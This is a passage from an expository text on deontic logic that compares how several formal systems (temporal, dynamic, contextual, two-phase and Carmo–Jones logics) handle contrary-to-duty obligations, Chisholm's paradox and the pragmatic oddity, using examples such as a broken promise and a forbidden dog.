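Your duties change when options close, which can happen before the day of the breach. Suppose you promised to help your friend on an island on Friday, but you skip Thursday's ferry, the last one before the weekend. It is then settled that you will not help her on Friday, so your duty to apologise begins on Thursday. Until the ferry leaves, you also have a duty to catch it, because you catch it in every history where you keep your promise.

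The idea of attaching times to duties goes back to the late 1960s, when Richard Montague and Brian Chellas built some of the first systems with both deontic and temporal operators. Thomason's *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (1981) develops a theory he first presented in December 1970. Hilpinen reports in *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981) that mimeographed copies had circulated among deontic logicians for years. Hilpinen's volume also contains a "tree" system by Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman, who discuss contrary-to-duty obligations and use separate operators for obligation, time and what is settled. Van Eck's Groningen dissertation of the same year makes both necessity and obligation relative to times.

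### The promise in Rönnedal's logic

In *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox*, Rönnedal (2018) combines dates with the two-place operator and a ranking of worlds. His models have separate sets of worlds and times instead of a tree, and an accessibility relation determines which worlds are still possible at each time. He proves that all his proof systems are sound and some are complete.

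The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this logic to the promise example. There, k means "you keep your promise" and a means "you apologise". R₁A means that A is true on Monday, R₂A means that A is true on Friday, and R₃A means that A is true on Saturday.

1. R₁O(R₂k/⊤): on Monday, you ought to keep your promise on Friday.
2. R₁O(R₃¬a/R₂k): on Monday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, given that you keep it.
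3. R₁O(R₃a/R₂¬k): on Monday, you ought to apologise on Saturday, given that you do not keep it.
4. R₂¬k: on Friday, you do not keep it.

Each duty has two dates, one for when it holds and one for when you must act. Deontic detachment from lines 1 and 2 gives R₁O(R₃¬a/⊤), so on Monday you have a duty not to apologise on Saturday. Lines 3 and 4 do not give you a duty on Monday to apologise on Saturday, because it is not yet settled that you will break the promise.

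Line 4 is settled by Friday, but line 3 describes a rule that holds on Monday. To derive a duty to apologise, R₂O(R₃a/⊤), one has to add the premise that the rule still holds on Friday, R₂O(R₃a/R₂¬k). Requiring this premise is reasonable because rules can change in the meantime. For example, your friend might tell you on Thursday that she won't want an apology if you can't come.

Van Eck used the name "dilemma of commitment and detachment" for the choice between always detaching and never detaching. Rönnedal avoids the dilemma by detaching a duty only when its condition concerns the past or present, or is otherwise settled. This removes the contradiction in the promise example, but a contradiction remains when two duties with opposite contents both have settled conditions.

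The breach can still be expressed in the logic afterwards. On Friday, once it is too late to help, you no longer have a duty to do so, but it remains true that on Monday you had a duty to help on Friday, and that you did not help. A definition of violation must also require that the duty lasted until you could no longer fulfil it. Otherwise, if your friend released you from the promise on Wednesday and you did not help, the definition would wrongly count this as a violation.

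Many duties have a deadline rather than a fixed day. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, 2021) attaches time intervals to norms and combines them with a reparation operator, so a drafter can specify how long someone has to comply and what they must do if they do not.

### Circumstances and prescribed acts

Castañeda's solution does not need dates. As Hilpinen summarises it, he distinguishes an act considered as a circumstance from the same act considered practically, as something to do. "You keep your promise" is a proposition, which is true or false. In "you ought to keep your promise", "ought" is followed by a "practition", which is neither true nor false.

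In the promise example, keeping the promise is a practition in the primary obligation but a proposition in the condition of the according-to-duty obligation. Because the two do not match, we cannot derive a duty not to apologise. Breaking the promise is a proposition both in the condition of the contrary-to-duty obligation and in the statement that you break it, so these match and it follows that you ought to apologise.

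Castañeda called this the simplest solution to all the paradoxes "in one fell swoop". But unless the rule applies only to settled facts, it implies that if you are going to break your promise, you already have a duty on Monday to apologise on Saturday. Decew made the same objection to the counterfactual solution. The distinction between circumstances and prescribed acts can prevent the contradiction, but it does not determine when a circumstance should start to count.

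### Meyer's dynamic logic

In 1988 the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer proposed a logic of obligation based on dynamic logic, which describes what is true after an action. Meyer's retrospective *Deontic Dynamic Logic* traces the idea to Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 had defined obligation using a constant V for a bad state of affairs. On Anderson's definition, A is obligatory if its failure implies V. Meyer applied the same idea to actions. If α is an action and −α is not doing it, the definitions are:

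- [α]A: A holds after every way of doing α.
- F(α), "α is forbidden": [α]V, so doing α leads to a violation.
- P(α), "α is permitted": α is not forbidden.
- O(α), "α is obligatory": F(−α), so not doing α leads to a violation.

F(α) is true only if every way of doing α leads to a violation, so driving home is not forbidden just because you could speed on the way. Under an alternative definition, an act is forbidden if at least one way of doing it leads to a violation, so driving home would be forbidden. Anglberger compares the two definitions in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* and finds that both have implausible consequences.

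Now let k and a stand for the acts of keeping the promise and apologising. The first three sentences of the promise example become:

1. O(k)
2. [k]O(−a)
3. [−k]O(a)

In Meyer's logic a sequence of two acts is obligatory if the first act is obligatory and the second is obligatory after it. Lines 1 and 2 therefore make it obligatory to keep the promise and then not apologise. Line 1 also means that not keeping the promise leads to a state marked as a violation, and by line 3 you ought to apologise in that state.

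The logic has no translation for the fourth sentence, that you do not keep your promise. Meyer acknowledges this limitation, which arises because dynamic logic describes what would result from an action, not whether anyone performs it. In 1988 he had suggested adding a predicate for actions already done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that you would then have a duty both to keep the promise and to apologise. But its derivation assumes that O(k) still holds after the breach. A defender could say that O(k) holds only in the state before the breach, where you still have the choice.

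### Anglberger's proof and Meyer's reply

Albert Anglberger argued in 2008 that the logic has a much worse problem. Suppose we add the principle that an act and its omission are never both obligatory, which is the counterpart of SDL's principle D. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of his proof that no possible act is then forbidden. In outline, for any acts α and β:

1. If α is forbidden, so is α followed by β.
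2. A sequence is forbidden only if its second act is forbidden after the first. So if α is forbidden, β is forbidden after α.
3. Since β can be any act, not doing β is also forbidden after α. So after α, both doing β and not doing β are obligatory.
4. By the added principle, no state contains such a conflict. So α cannot lead to any state, which means that nobody can do it.

Line 2 is a problem even without the added principle. If breaking the promise is forbidden, every act is forbidden after the breach, including apologising and not apologising. O(k) alone therefore implies both the contrary-to-duty obligation [−k]O(a) and [−k]O(−a), a duty not to apologise after breaking the promise.

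Meyer replies that the argument applies to a simplified version of his logic. In his algebra of actions, α covers every course of events that begins with α, including those that continue with β. So α is the same action as "α, or α followed by β". If equal actions were always interchangeable, F(α) would imply line 1. But they are not always interchangeable in Meyer's semantics, because forbidding α requires a violation immediately after α, while forbidding α followed by β requires one after β, and β may have removed the violation.

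It seems right to stop the proof at line 1, which assumes that nothing you do later can undo a violation. A logic of reparation should not take that for granted. A borrower who returns a book late and then pays the fine may end up in good standing, even though returning it late was forbidden.

Meyer admits that the logic becomes less elegant. In ordinary dynamic logic, whatever holds after α and also after −α holds after "α or not α". In his system this can fail. Suppose doing α and not doing α each take one minute, so the clock has advanced by a minute after either. But "α or not α" places no restriction on what happens, so Meyer evaluates its result immediately, before the clock has moved. Later work often avoids such complications by allowing negation only for basic actions.

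In 1996, Ron van der Meyden pointed out a different problem with looking only at the state after an action. If opening a door is permitted after killing the president, then the whole sequence of killing the president and opening the door is permitted. Van der Meyden solved this by classifying the steps themselves as permitted or not. A sequence is permitted only if every step in it is, so permission to open the door no longer makes the whole sequence permitted.

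The original definition also makes harmless acts forbidden after a breach. If you break your promise and then eat breakfast, you are still in a violation state, so eating breakfast counts as forbidden. Frank Dignum, Meyer and Roel Wieringa therefore proposed in 1994 to compare the states before and after an act. Breaking the promise leads from a state without a violation to one with a violation, so it is a deterioration. Eating breakfast doesn't change whether there is a violation, so it is indifferent. Apologising is an improvement if it removes the violation. Whether an apology is enough to do so is a moral question that someone has to answer before using the logic.

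### Breach and repair at the same time

Temporal solutions need some time between the breach and the repair. The rules that ban dogs but require a warning sign if there is a dog leave no such gap, and in Rönnedal's logic they are inconsistent with there being a dog.

The contradiction does not depend on the rules about signs. The proof in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the principles that present facts are settled and that whatever is settled is obligatory. If there is a dog now, then there ought to be a dog now, which contradicts the ban. So no one can violate a duty that concerns the moment at which it holds.

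A defender could date the rules earlier than the facts, so that on Monday there ought to be no dog on Friday, and no sign on Friday if there is no dog then. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any plausible dating makes the rules consistent. This one does, since it has the same form as the promise, but it is a poor guide to action. Suppose the owner could give the dog away until Friday but does not. On Thursday he ought to have no dog on Friday and therefore no sign. On Friday it is settled that there is a dog and no sign. He never had an unconditional duty to put up a sign, though his visitors needed one.

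The gentle murder example raises the same problem. Prakken and Sergot also use it against the solutions of Castañeda and Meyer, which they read as treating the condition of a duty as a state of affairs and its content as an act. In the gentle murder example, the condition and the content are both acts.

The objection is weaker than it looks against Castañeda, because he can treat the murder as a circumstance even though it is an act. Smith's duty is then only to be gentle. This is the same as the scope reply to Forrester, and it fails for beheading too.

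Meyer answers the objection by giving each norm its own violation marker. For instance, murdering Jones could lead to V₁, and murdering him without being gentle could also lead to V₂. A brutal murderer then violates both norms, while a gentle one violates only the first. The norms don't imply a duty to murder, because the second only forbids a brutal murder.

### Duties without an agent

Only the action-based solutions have trouble with the car whose warning light ought to come on. Meyer's operator applies only to actions, so his original system has no formula for this duty. Logics of "seeing to it that", which are also action-based, have no formula for it either, because every obligation in them concerns what some agent brings about.

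One could try to turn each such duty into a duty to act. Prakken and Sergot's rule that a fence has to be white shows why this is difficult. If the previous owner painted the fence white, the present owner complies without doing anything, so a duty to paint it would require too much. A duty not to paint it any colour but white would be too weak, because an owner whose fence is already brown could fulfil it by leaving the fence brown.

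In 1996 Meyer, d'Altan and Wieringa argued that duties about how things ought to be do not reduce to duties to act, and they combined Meyer's dynamic logic with SDL to express both. The combined logic can express that the light ought to be on, but Meyer himself says that the SDL part cannot represent contrary-to-duty obligations adequately. A set like the car example still leads to Chisholm's paradox in the combined logic.

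### Telling before going

In Chisholm's own story, Jones has to decide whether to telephone before it is settled whether he goes. Suppose he can call only at noon but can leave as late as one o'clock. At noon he can still go, so he ought to call. By one o'clock it is settled that he is staying at home, but it is also settled whether he called. The unconditional duty not to call therefore never comes into force, although the conditional duty not to call if he stays at home holds throughout.

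The defender's reply, that Jones ought to go and to call, is a good answer if Jones asks whether he may skip the call. It is less helpful to a friend who knows that Jones will not go and wants to stop him from misleading the neighbours. To express what is wrong with calling when Jones will not go, a logic needs to compare the histories that are not best. Van der Torre and Tan (1998), in *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox*, extend the temporal solution in this direction by combining times with preferences.

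Meyer distinguishes three versions of Chisholm's set, depending on whether the second act comes after the first, at the same time or before it. He reports that his logic can represent all three if each norm has its own violation marker. For the version where the call comes first, one could write the rules as follows:

- Whether or not Jones calls, not going afterwards leads to V₁.
- If he does not call, going afterwards leads to V₂.
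- If he calls, not going afterwards leads to V₃.

| What Jones does | Violations |
|---|---|
| calls and goes | none |
| does not call but goes | V₂ |
| does not call and stays at home | V₁ |
| calls and stays at home | V₁ and V₃ |

If there were only a single marker V and Jones had not called, he would reach a violation whether or not he went. Going and not going would then both be obligatory, and the principle that excludes such conflicts would imply that he cannot fail to call. Separate markers avoid this, and the number of violations in each row of the table matches the ranking in the four-world model. The friend can see from the table that a false announcement is worse than silence. But the table does not give Jones a duty to keep silent, because the logic cannot express that he is going to stay at home.

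## Duties relative to a context, and the pragmatic oddity

Suppose a logic keeps a broken duty in force and also derives the duty that the breach brings with it. The result can be odd even when it is consistent. Let d mean "there is a dog" and s mean "there is a warning sign", and suppose that a cottage has a dog despite a ban:

1. O¬d (there ought to be no dog)
2. d → Os (if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign)
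3. d (there is a dog)
4. Os (from 2 and 3)
5. O(¬d and s) (from 1 and 4)

Line 5 follows in SDL because if ¬d and s each hold in every ideal world, so does their conjunction. Every ideal world therefore has a sign warning visitors about a dog that does not exist. Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity in 1996.

Line 5 is consistent, since a sign can stand in front of a cottage without a dog, and none of these rules forbids that. But it counts against the logic because nobody who wrote or read the rules would accept it. An owner who followed line 5 would give the dog away and then put up a sign to warn people about the dog.

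Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, use a promise instead. If you break it, you ought to keep it and apologise for not keeping it, which nobody can do. They see nothing odd in having both duties at once, and think the problem arises only when the logic combines them into a single duty. Their example is closer to a contradiction than the dog example, because apologising for a breach implies that there was one. Adding that implication as a theorem turns the example into Forrester's paradox.

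Forbidding the step from OA and OB to O(A and B) would rule out an inference that people routinely make. In *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan (2000) discuss an example based on van Fraassen's work. If you ought to honour your father or your mother, and ought not to honour your mother, then you ought to honour your father. Proving this requires combining the two duties.

### Taking a breach as given

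Prakken and Sergot make each duty relative to a context, a situation that someone treats as given when deciding what to do. For example, when Smith considers how to kill Jones, he takes it for granted that he will kill him. A legislator can foresee this and tell people in Smith's position to be gentle, without accepting the killing as a fixed fact. Outside the context, the killing remains forbidden.

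In Prakken and Sergot's first system, from 1996, the sign rule gives the owner a duty relative to the context d, in which there is a dog. This does not imply Os, the unconditional duty to put up a sign. Their second system, from 1997, uses ranked worlds as Hansson and Lewis did, but they read O(s/d) as a contextual obligation. Such an obligation becomes unconditional only when its context is settled, whereas an ordinary conditional obligation becomes unconditional when its condition comes true.

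This prevents the oddity. O¬d is true as long as the owner can still give the dog away. If he no longer can, Os is true instead. The two are never true together, so line 5 never follows.

Carmo and Jones object that the owner then has an unconditional duty to put up a sign only once he has no duty to be without a dog. Parent, in *Why be Afraid of Identity?*, replies on behalf of Prakken and Sergot that this is their point, because by then the dog is unavoidable. That reply is fair when the dog is unavoidable, but most dogs are avoidable, and visitors need the warning anyway. In these ordinary cases the logic yields only O(s/d), which guides an owner only if he is prepared to treat having the dog as settled.

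Prakken and Sergot read the according-to-duty rule, "if there is no dog, there must be no sign", as an ordinary conditional, so the absence of a dog is enough to make a sign forbidden. They accept that this rule then differs in form from the contrary-to-duty rule, since only the according-to-duty rule is a primary obligation. This breaks two of Carmo and Jones's requirements. Breaking the last one is more serious, because a drafter who repeals the ban on dogs would also have to retranslate the rule about signs.

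Contextual obligations can conflict, and then someone has to weigh them. Suppose you ought not to mention a friend's personal problem in company, but you do. You may then have reasons both to apologise and to let the matter rest. Prakken and Sergot point out that even if weighing these reasons shows you ought to apologise, this is still a duty within the context of having mentioned the problem. You don't need to weigh it against the original duty, which you have simply violated.

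### Whether a killer ought to kill

Critics have often called O(A/A), Åqvist's axiom Id, a fundamental flaw of ranked-world semantics because it seems to imply that a killer ought to kill.

Prakken and Sergot reply that, on the contextual reading, the formula already takes the killing as given, so Smith could violate it only by both killing and not killing. The formula yields an unconditional duty only if A is settled. They see nothing particularly odd in calling an unalterable fact obligatory, and compare this to SDL, where every tautology is obligatory.

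Parent agrees with them. The objection relies on Hume's law that no "ought" follows from an "is", and he points out that O(A/A) would break this law only in a logic with unrestricted factual detachment. He considers it harmless to call a settled fact obligatory, since nobody can change the fact.

Carmo and Jones answer that it must be possible to violate a genuine duty. Parent concedes that "you ought to" suggests "you might not", but treats this as a matter of conversation, not logic. Saying that some of the guests left suggests that not all did, though the sentence would still be true if all had left. Likewise, saying that something ought to be the case suggests that it is not yet settled.

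I doubt the comparison works. A speaker can cancel the suggestion about the guests by adding "in fact, they all did". But "Smith ought to kill Jones, in fact nothing can stop him now" does not sound like a true statement with a misleading suggestion removed. The defence is better off without the comparison. A defender can instead treat O as a technical operator that agrees with the ordinary "ought" only while there is still a choice.

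The defence also depends on defining OB as O(B/⊤). Parent considers two alternatives:

- Von Wright counted B as obligatory if it is obligatory given everything that is true of the actual world. Only the actual world fits that description, so it is also the best world that does, and every fact becomes obligatory. But everything obligatory also becomes a fact, so nobody could ever violate a duty.
- Åqvist counted B as obligatory if it is obligatory given at least one true statement. This brings back unrestricted factual detachment, and O(A/A) again makes every fact obligatory. But with this definition the owner of a dog also ought to have a sign and ought not to have one, since the second duty follows from facts about the cottage that leave out the dog.

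Parent rejects both definitions because of these further results, which do not depend on O(A/A).

### Duties that survive a breach

Smith's code forbids killing. It also forbids offering anyone a cigarette, but requires killers to offer their victim one first. Let k mean "Smith kills" and c mean "Smith offers a cigarette". A ranking of possible worlds can satisfy O¬k, O¬c and O(c/k) together, because Smith neither kills nor offers a cigarette in the best world, and he offers a cigarette in the best world where he kills.

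Prakken and Sergot accept that this is one way to read the code. On another reading, which they find very natural, a killer ought to do whatever brings him as close as possible to the ideal. A killer breaks two bans if he offers a cigarette but only one if he doesn't, so the code contradicts itself. They assume that the authorities have ruled out exceptions, since otherwise one could read the cigarette rule as an exception to the ban on cigarettes.

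The second reading also matters for ordinary duties. If you ought to visit a neighbour's birthday party and pay your taxes the week after, skipping the party does not excuse you from the taxes. But once you have skipped it, the best futures still open to you differ from those that were best before, and the usual logics of branching time do not ensure that you pay your taxes in them. Prakken and Sergot once thought temporal logics handled such cases without difficulty, but they withdrew that view because of this example.

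They use "downward inheritance" for a principle that carries a duty from a wider context to a narrower one, and "upward inheritance" for the reverse. They wanted a context to introduce new duties only if it contains a breach, so their first system had a strong upward principle: if A is permitted, and B is obligatory in the context A, then B is obligatory in general.

Ranked worlds do not validate this, and with ordinary conditions it would be absurd. You may have guests, and if you have guests you ought to offer them coffee, but you have no general duty to offer coffee. The premises do imply that offering coffee is permitted. This weaker principle has an equivalent form that is more useful for checking a code. If B is obligatory in general but forbidden in the context A, then A is forbidden. For example, O¬c and O(c/k) imply O¬k.

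Downward inheritance is harder. The first system allowed a duty to carry over into a context under two conditions:

- One can still comply with the duty in that context.
- One can violate the duty without being in that context.

The ban on cigarettes meets both conditions. Smith can kill without offering a cigarette, and he can offer one without killing, so the ban applies to killers too and contradicts the cigarette rule. The ban on killing fails the first, since a killer cannot comply with it. The ban on gentle killing, which follows from the ban on killing, fails the second, since nobody can violate it without killing. So neither ban on killing conflicts with the duty to kill gently, and the gentle murder example stays consistent.

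Leon van der Torre found examples where these conditions gave unacceptable results, and Prakken and Sergot later gave a general argument against them. Suppose a cottage ought to have no dog and no fence, and the context is that it has exactly one of the two. The ban on dogs carries over to this context because the owner can comply with it there, by having only a fence, and can violate it outside the context, by having both. The ban on fences carries over for the same reason. The cottage then ought to have neither, which is impossible in a context where it has exactly one. If duties carried over under these conditions, ranked worlds could never contain two independent duties.

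Adding another condition would not help. Whether a duty still holds in a context depends on which other duties conflict with it there, and a code may always contain another conflicting duty.

### Stated and implied duties

The 1997 system therefore uses the ranking of worlds to determine which duties survive. One world ranks above another if the other violates all the same duties and at least one more. Duties from wider contexts take priority, and a contextual obligation only refines the order among worlds that satisfy those duties equally well. Two worlds that violate different duties may be incomparable. For example, if a cottage has either a dog or a fence but not both, the two possibilities are incomparable, so neither ban carries over and the impossible duty disappears.

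At first, Prakken and Sergot counted violations of every duty that is true in the model, including those that merely follow from others. This made the gentle murder example inconsistent. Only a gentle murder violates the implied ban on gentle murder, so it could not rank above a brutal one.

When ranking the worlds where a duty has been violated, they decided to count only duties that the code states explicitly. Their example is a code that forbids dogs and adds that any dog must be a poodle. This code is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if it also states that there must be no poodles, even though that ban already followed from the ban on dogs. They still treat implied duties as obligatory, since someone who forbids dogs forbids poodles too.

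Under this approach, stated bans on dogs and on fences together imply that an owner with a dog still ought to have no fence. Adding another stated duty can cancel this conclusion. Suppose no dog may run loose and only a fence can prevent it. An owner with a dog must then break either the fence ban or the new rule, and neither choice is better than the other. The logic is therefore non-monotonic, but a contrary-to-duty obligation never defeats the primary one.

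Prakken and Sergot present this as a sketch and say that they avoided it for as long as possible. One drawback is that a cautious lawyer who adds "including poodles" to a ban on dogs might expect to change nothing, but could make the code inconsistent. But a legislator who specifically bans poodles and then requires dogs to be poodles has clearly made a mistake, and it is useful for a logic to detect it.

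### Two-phase deontic logic

van der Torre and Tan get similar results by restricting the order of steps in a proof. A derivation that makes the gentle murder contradictory, with m for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "he does so gently", goes as follows:

1. O(¬m/⊤) (the primary obligation)
2. O(¬g/⊤) (from 1, since not murdering implies not murdering gently)
3. O(¬g/m) (from 2, by strengthening the antecedent)
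4. O(g and ¬g/m) (from 3 and the contrary-to-duty obligation O(g/m))

Weakening a duty's content and strengthening its condition are each useful on their own. But weakening the content first, in line 2, and then strengthening the condition produces a duty for murderers that nobody can fulfil together with the duty it came from. Two-phase logic allows strengthening conditions and combining duties only in the first phase, and weakening contents only in the second. This rules out line 3. One also cannot go straight from line 1 to O(¬m/m), because a condition may be strengthened only if the duty can still be fulfilled.

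The same restriction prevents Chisholm's contradiction. Jones ought both to go and to tell his neighbours, so it follows in the second phase that he ought to tell them. But the condition that he stays at home can no longer be added at that stage of the proof.

The two phases use the same ranking in different ways. A first-phase duty O(B/A) requires that no A-world without B be at least as good as any A-world with B. This is close to the strict rule that Prakken and Sergot dismissed as much too strong, except that it allows the worlds to be incomparable. A second-phase duty only has to meet the condition that Lewis and van Fraassen used, which requires at least one A-world with B such that no A-world without B is at least as good as it.

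Two-phase logic also allows genuine conflicts of duty, so the codes that the 1997 system makes inconsistent lead to a dilemma instead:

| Code | Ranked worlds | Counting stated duties | Two-phase logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| no killing; killers must be gentle | consistent | consistent | no conflict |
| no killing; no cigarettes; killers must offer one | consistent | inconsistent | dilemma for killers |
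| no dogs; any dog must be a poodle | consistent | consistent | no conflict |
| the same, and no poodles | consistent | inconsistent | dilemma for dog owners |

In this logic too, the wording of a code affects which duties follow from it. As van der Torre and Tan observe, separate duties to do A and to do B imply a combined duty to do both, and the combined duty implies each of them. But only the separate duties imply that you ought to do A given that you fail to do B. So if a code bans dogs and fences in a single clause, an owner with a dog escapes the ban on fences. Makinson and van der Torre's input/output logic has the same weakness.

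### When two duties combine

These logics avoid the pragmatic oddity by never deriving Os from the mere fact that there is a dog. Governatori and Rotolo do derive Os, but they allow two duties to be combined only if neither depends on violating the other, an idea they credit to Parent and van der Torre.

They work in defeasible deontic logic, where a proof is a list of lines and each line uses only facts, rules and earlier lines. One may add O(A and B) if OA and OB are already in the list, ¬A does not come before OB, and ¬B does not come before OA. For the dog, the proof is:

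1. O¬d (from the ban)
2. d (the fact)
3. Os (from 2 and the sign rule)

The breach in line 2 comes before line 3, so ¬d and s do not combine. Reordering the lines does not help, because the sign rule applies only given the fact that there is a dog. The owner has both duties and violates the first, but he has no duty to be without a dog and have a sign. If the code also bans fences, one can combine the two bans before mentioning the dog, so the owner ought to have neither a dog nor a fence.

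The test also covers indirect dependence. If having a dog makes someone a registered keeper, and keepers must have insurance, the duty to insure depends on the dog, so it does not combine with the ban on dogs. But two contrary-to-duty obligations may combine with each other. For example, an owner with both a dog and a fence ought to have a sign and a white fence.

Relying on the order of lines in a proof can block a correct conclusion. Suppose an insurer requires a warning sign at every cottage, with or without a dog. The owner then really ought to have a sign and no dog. A proof reaches this conclusion if it derives the duty to have a sign from the insurer's rule before introducing the fact that there is a dog, but not if it starts with that fact.

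*Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) replaces the order of lines with a test that removes the breach from the facts, along with every rule that could establish it, and checks whether the other duty still follows. Without the dog, the sign rule no longer yields a duty to have a sign, so the two duties do not combine. If the insurer's rule is added, the duty to have a sign still follows, so they combine. The test runs in polynomial time.

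The test also gives sensible results when there are two breaches. Suppose the code also bans bulls and requires the same sign for a bull, and the owner has both animals. If we remove the dog, the bull still requires the sign, so there ought to be a sign and no dog. By the same reasoning, there ought to be a sign and no bull. But if we remove both animals, nothing requires the sign, so there is no duty to have a sign and neither animal.

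Anyone who defines obligation as whatever holds in all the best worlds cannot use this solution. If ¬d and s each hold in all of those worlds, so does "¬d and s", however the two duties arose. Keeping that definition while still deriving a duty to put up the sign requires a second set of best worlds for that duty, so Carmo and Jones use two operators.

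## Ideal and actual obligations in the Carmo–Jones logic

Suppose the owner of a cottage has decided to keep a forbidden dog, though he could still give it away. Carmo and Jones represent this with two sets of possible worlds. The wider set includes worlds where he gives the dog away, and relative to that set he ought to have no dog. The narrower set contains only the worlds consistent with his decision, and relative to it he ought to put up a warning sign. Each duty has its own operator, so the two never combine into a duty to have a sign and no dog.

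### Two ways for a fact to be fixed

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the two kinds of necessity behind these sets. □ₐA means that A is fixed given, among other things, what the people concerned have decided to do. □ₚA means that A would be fixed whatever they decided. ◇ₐA and ◇ₚA mean that A is still possible in the corresponding sense. If Jones has decided to stay at home but his car works, □ₐ¬h is true and □ₚ¬h is false. If a flood has cut off the road, both are true.

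In a model, av(w) is the set of worlds still open at world w given people's decisions, and pv(w) is the set of worlds open if they can decide differently. Every world in av(w) is also in pv(w), and av(w) is never empty. The world w belongs to pv(w) but need not belong to av(w), so □ₐ¬h does not imply ¬h. For example, if Jones has decided to stay at home, he may still change his mind and go.

The remaining part of the model is a function called ob. A context is a set of worlds, and ob assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory if those are the only worlds available. The three kinds of duty are then:

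- O(B/A) is true if A and B can be true together, and B is obligatory in every context where A is fixed and B is still possible.
- OₐB, an actual obligation, is true at w if B is obligatory in the context av(w) and false in at least one world there.
- OᵢB, an ideal obligation, is true at w if B is obligatory in the context pv(w) and false in at least one world there.

In *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) call the ideal obligations "primary", but a duty can be ideal in this sense even if breaking it gives no one a further duty.

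An actual or ideal duty to bring about B requires that B could be false, so nobody has such a duty to do what is unavoidable. If Jones can no longer go, a ranking of worlds gives him a duty to stay at home, whereas this logic gives him no duty either to go or to stay. Dov Gabbay and Karl Schlechta, who analysed the 2002 version of the logic in 2010, ask whether someone who cannot kill his grandmother is no longer obliged not to, and whether there are no laws for jail inmates. A defender can answer that the conditional duty O(he does not kill/⊤) still applies to the inmate, because conditional duties do not depend on which worlds are open to him.

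### Detachment and Chisholm's set

The logic allows factual detachment only from a condition that is fixed in the relevant sense, and only if the duty can still be both kept and broken:

- (O(B/A) and □ₐA and ◇ₐB and ◇ₐ¬B) → OₐB
- (O(B/A) and □ₚA and ◇ₚB and ◇ₚ¬B) → OᵢB

The first rule is valid because □ₐA means that A is fixed in av(w), and ◇ₐB means that B is still possible there. By the definition of O(B/A), B is then obligatory in av(w). The last premise satisfies the requirement that B could be false. The proof of the second rule is the same, with pv(w) in place of av(w).

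A further rule moves the condition of a duty into its content. If A ∧ B and A ∧ ¬B are both possible in the sense of ◇ₚ, then O(B/A) implies Oᵢ(A → B). A matching rule holds for Oₐ.

Now suppose Jones has decided not to go but still could, and has not yet called his neighbours. The premises are O(h/⊤), O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h, and these facts about what is open: □ₐ¬h, ◇ₚ(h and t), ◇ₚ(h and ¬t), ◇ₐt and ◇ₐ¬t.

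1. Oᵢh (from O(h/⊤), because ⊤ is always fixed and he could go or stay)
2. Oᵢ(h → t) (from O(t/h), because he could go with or without calling)
3. Oᵢ(h and t) (from 1 and 2, by combining the two duties)
4. Oₐ¬t (from O(¬t/¬h) and □ₐ¬h, because he could still call or not)

Ideally Jones ought to go and tell them he is coming, but actually he ought not to tell them. Lines 3 and 4 are consistent because they use different operators. The logic still represents the breach, since Oᵢh and ¬h are both true. If he stays at home but tells them he is coming, he also violates Oᵢ(¬h → ¬t), which follows from the third premise in the same way as line 2 follows from the second, so a false announcement counts as a worse breach than silence.

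The definition of O(B/A) makes detachment safe, but it is very demanding. In the Riggs case, a man murdered his grandfather, who had left him money in a valid will. If O(he inherits/the will is valid) were true, it would be actually obligatory that he inherits for as long as the court could decide either way, regardless of the murder. So a drafter has to write the exception for murderers into the condition, as with the ban on fences.

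### Whether a decision cancels a duty

The Internet Encyclopedia asks which kind of duty, ideal or actual, should guide action. Suppose you have decided not to keep your promise to help your friend. Ideally you ought to help her and not apologise, and actually you ought to apologise. You cannot fulfil both duties, so the encyclopedia concludes that they cannot both guide you. If only ideal duties guide action, actual ones have no purpose. If only actual duties do, your duty to help stops guiding you as soon as you decide not to help, although you can still change your mind, and so anyone could escape a duty just by intending to break it.

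A defender can reply that the two duties guide different choices. The ideal duty is a reason for Jones to reconsider, and the actual duty is what he should do if he doesn't. Advice at two levels can be useful even when nobody could follow all of it. For example, a doctor may tell a smoker to quit, and to smoke outdoors if he won't.

This reply seems right, and it makes the logic useful in the case that defeated the temporal solutions, where Jones has to decide whether to call while he can still go. The logic yields both the duty to go and call and the advice not to call, which a friend who knows his plans would give him. But it doesn't determine whether Jones should treat his own decision as fixed. The friend can take the decision as given, but Jones can revoke it, and av(w) does not show whose decisions have closed off which worlds. Gabbay and Schlechta make the related complaint that the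 logic should represent times and intentions explicitly, because leaving them implicit often leads to counterintuitive results.

The encyclopedia also objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings. On its view, both duties are of the same ordinary kind but are in force at different times. This explanation fits the broken promise, where the duty to apologise need not take effect until it is too late to help, but it does not fit Jones's case, because he needs both pieces of advice before he picks up the telephone.

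The legal theorist Jaap Hage thought in 2000 that Chisholm's paradox mixes two uses of deontic logic: reasoning about what is ideally the case and reasoning about what to do in the real world. He doubted that one logic could serve both uses unless it had a separate part for each. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, reads him as saying that Carmo and Jones had attempted the impossible. But in the passage Kjos-Hanssen quotes, Hage presents their logic as having both parts.

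### Conditions on ob

So far ob could be almost any function. Carmo and Jones restrict it with a list of conditions that changed from paper to paper:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5(a) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| 5(b) | If two propositions are true in the same worlds of a context, either both are obligatory there or neither is. |
| 5(c) | If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their conjunction. |
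| 5(d) | If B is obligatory in the context A, then "if A, then B" is obligatory in any wider context. |
| 5(e) | Whatever is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible. |
| 5(f) | Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them. |
| 5(g) | If B is obligatory in the context A, and C in the context B, then "B and C" is obligatory in the context A, provided all three can be true together. |

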